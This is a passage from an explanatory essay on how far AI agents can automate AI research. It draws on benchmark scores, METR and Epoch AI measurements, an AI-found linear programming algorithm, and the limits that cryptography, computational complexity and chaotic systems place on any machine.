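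In December, *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) presented a broader test of 45 research tasks. In each, the agent gets a working solution to improve and up to 12 hours on a powerful processor. Its score is how much of the gap between the initial solution and a perfect result it closes. If the initial solution gets 11% of problems right and the agent's gets 74%, the agent scores 71%. The best of 13 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 29.7%, compared with 24.9% for a version released about a month earlier. On tasks about pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, no model averaged more than 6.2%. Because a perfect result is sometimes impossible, these scores understate how much of the achievable improvement the models made.

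Results from everyday research fall in between. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. The average hides large differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) had cautioned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with such measures, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

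Agents that can't do research alone may still greatly speed up the people who can. If they take over 90% of a researcher's work and do it instantly, the researcher gets ten times as much done, even though the agents fail at the remaining 10%. That would reconcile Cotra's tenfold figure with the disappointing experiments, but it would also mean that the next tenfold gain has to come from the part of the work that agents are bad at.

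Much of that part seems to be work whose results are slow or difficult to check. METR regularly measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. Its latest update is Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). On the original tasks, the length models could complete had doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* likewise contrasts progress on easily verified tasks with two case studies of open-ended research.

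A single index of ability can't show how fast returns diminish. According to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, the Epoch Capabilities Index combines models' scores on more than 40 tests. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and that in November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, five points above the previous record. Over the same period, the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown several-fold each year. Exponentially growing inputs and roughly linear scores seem to fit Naam's remark about NP-hard problems, but nobody knows how much ability a point represents. A ten-point gain might mean a slightly better assistant or a machine that can replace a research team. High scores also don't guarantee good work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that neither of the two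 models at the top of the index met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

### Proofs that people had failed to find

AI has made its clearest advances beyond human researchers in mathematics, where proofs are hard to find but easy to check. One such advance was in linear programming, the problem of making the best use of limited resources. A bakery with limited flour and oven time might use it to choose the most profitable mix of bread and cakes. Polynomial-time algorithms have existed since 1979, but their number of arithmetic steps increased with the number of digits in the quantities and prices. Researchers had wanted a "strongly polynomial" algorithm, whose number of steps depends only on how many products and limits there are. In November 2026 OpenAI released one that its AI had found. Sophie Huiberts, who studies such algorithms, wrote in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!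 And strongly poly LP!* (2026) that this was one of the two big open problems in optimisation. Myhrvold had expected people to keep the work of devising more efficient ways for computers to calculate.

None of this conflicts with the hardness of finding proofs. The general problem is to decide whether a given statement has a formal proof within a given length. A computer can check a proposed proof quickly, and any SAT formula can be translated into such a statement, so the problem is NP-complete if the length limit counts towards the size of the input. If P ≠ NP, no fast method finds every short proof. But the proof about linear programming answers only one instance, and the machine, like human mathematicians, didn't need a method for all the others. Its success is therefore no evidence that P = NP, and the hardness of the general problem doesn't show that machines will fail at the next famous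 conjecture.

### Limits on every machine

Some limits apply to machines however intelligent they become. A modern cipher may have a key of 256 bits, which allows about 10⁷⁷ keys. A computer that tested 10³⁰ keys a second would need more than 10³⁹ years to try them all. This is a limit only if there is no shortcut, and nobody has proved that there isn't one. A machine might also read the messages without breaking the cipher. Gwern lists ways in which the US National Security Agency has got round good ciphers, including intercepting computers in the post, planting flaws in software and stealing the keys.

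Exact optimisation is another case, since no machine can quickly find the shortest tour on every map if P ≠ NP. But even a perfect mind could shorten the best known tour of the world's towns by no more than 0.05%. Where people and their software are already close to the best possible result, superhuman intelligence can add little, whatever the complexity of the problem.

Chaotic systems such as the weather limit prediction in a different way, because small measurement errors grow exponentially. If errors double every two days, extending a forecast by ten days takes measurements 32 times as accurate, and extending it by 60 days takes measurements about a billion times as accurate. More thinking can't replace the missing measurements. People sometimes avoid the need to predict by taking control, as when a pilot keeps an unstable aircraft level with constant small corrections. Gwern cites a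 remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann that we shall predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones.

Since such limits apply to people too, we can't use them to work out how far apart people and machines will be. For example, three solvers might each have one second to solve a problem. The first performs 1,000 steps a second, uses a method that takes 2ⁿ steps and can solve problems up to a size of about 10. The second uses the same method at 10¹⁸ steps a second and reaches about 60. The third is as fast as the second but has found a method that takes 1.1ⁿ steps, so it reaches about 435. Both methods take exponential time, and the problem could be NP-hard. Complexity theorists can work out how a method scales once somebody has found it, but they have no theorem about which methods a better mind would find.
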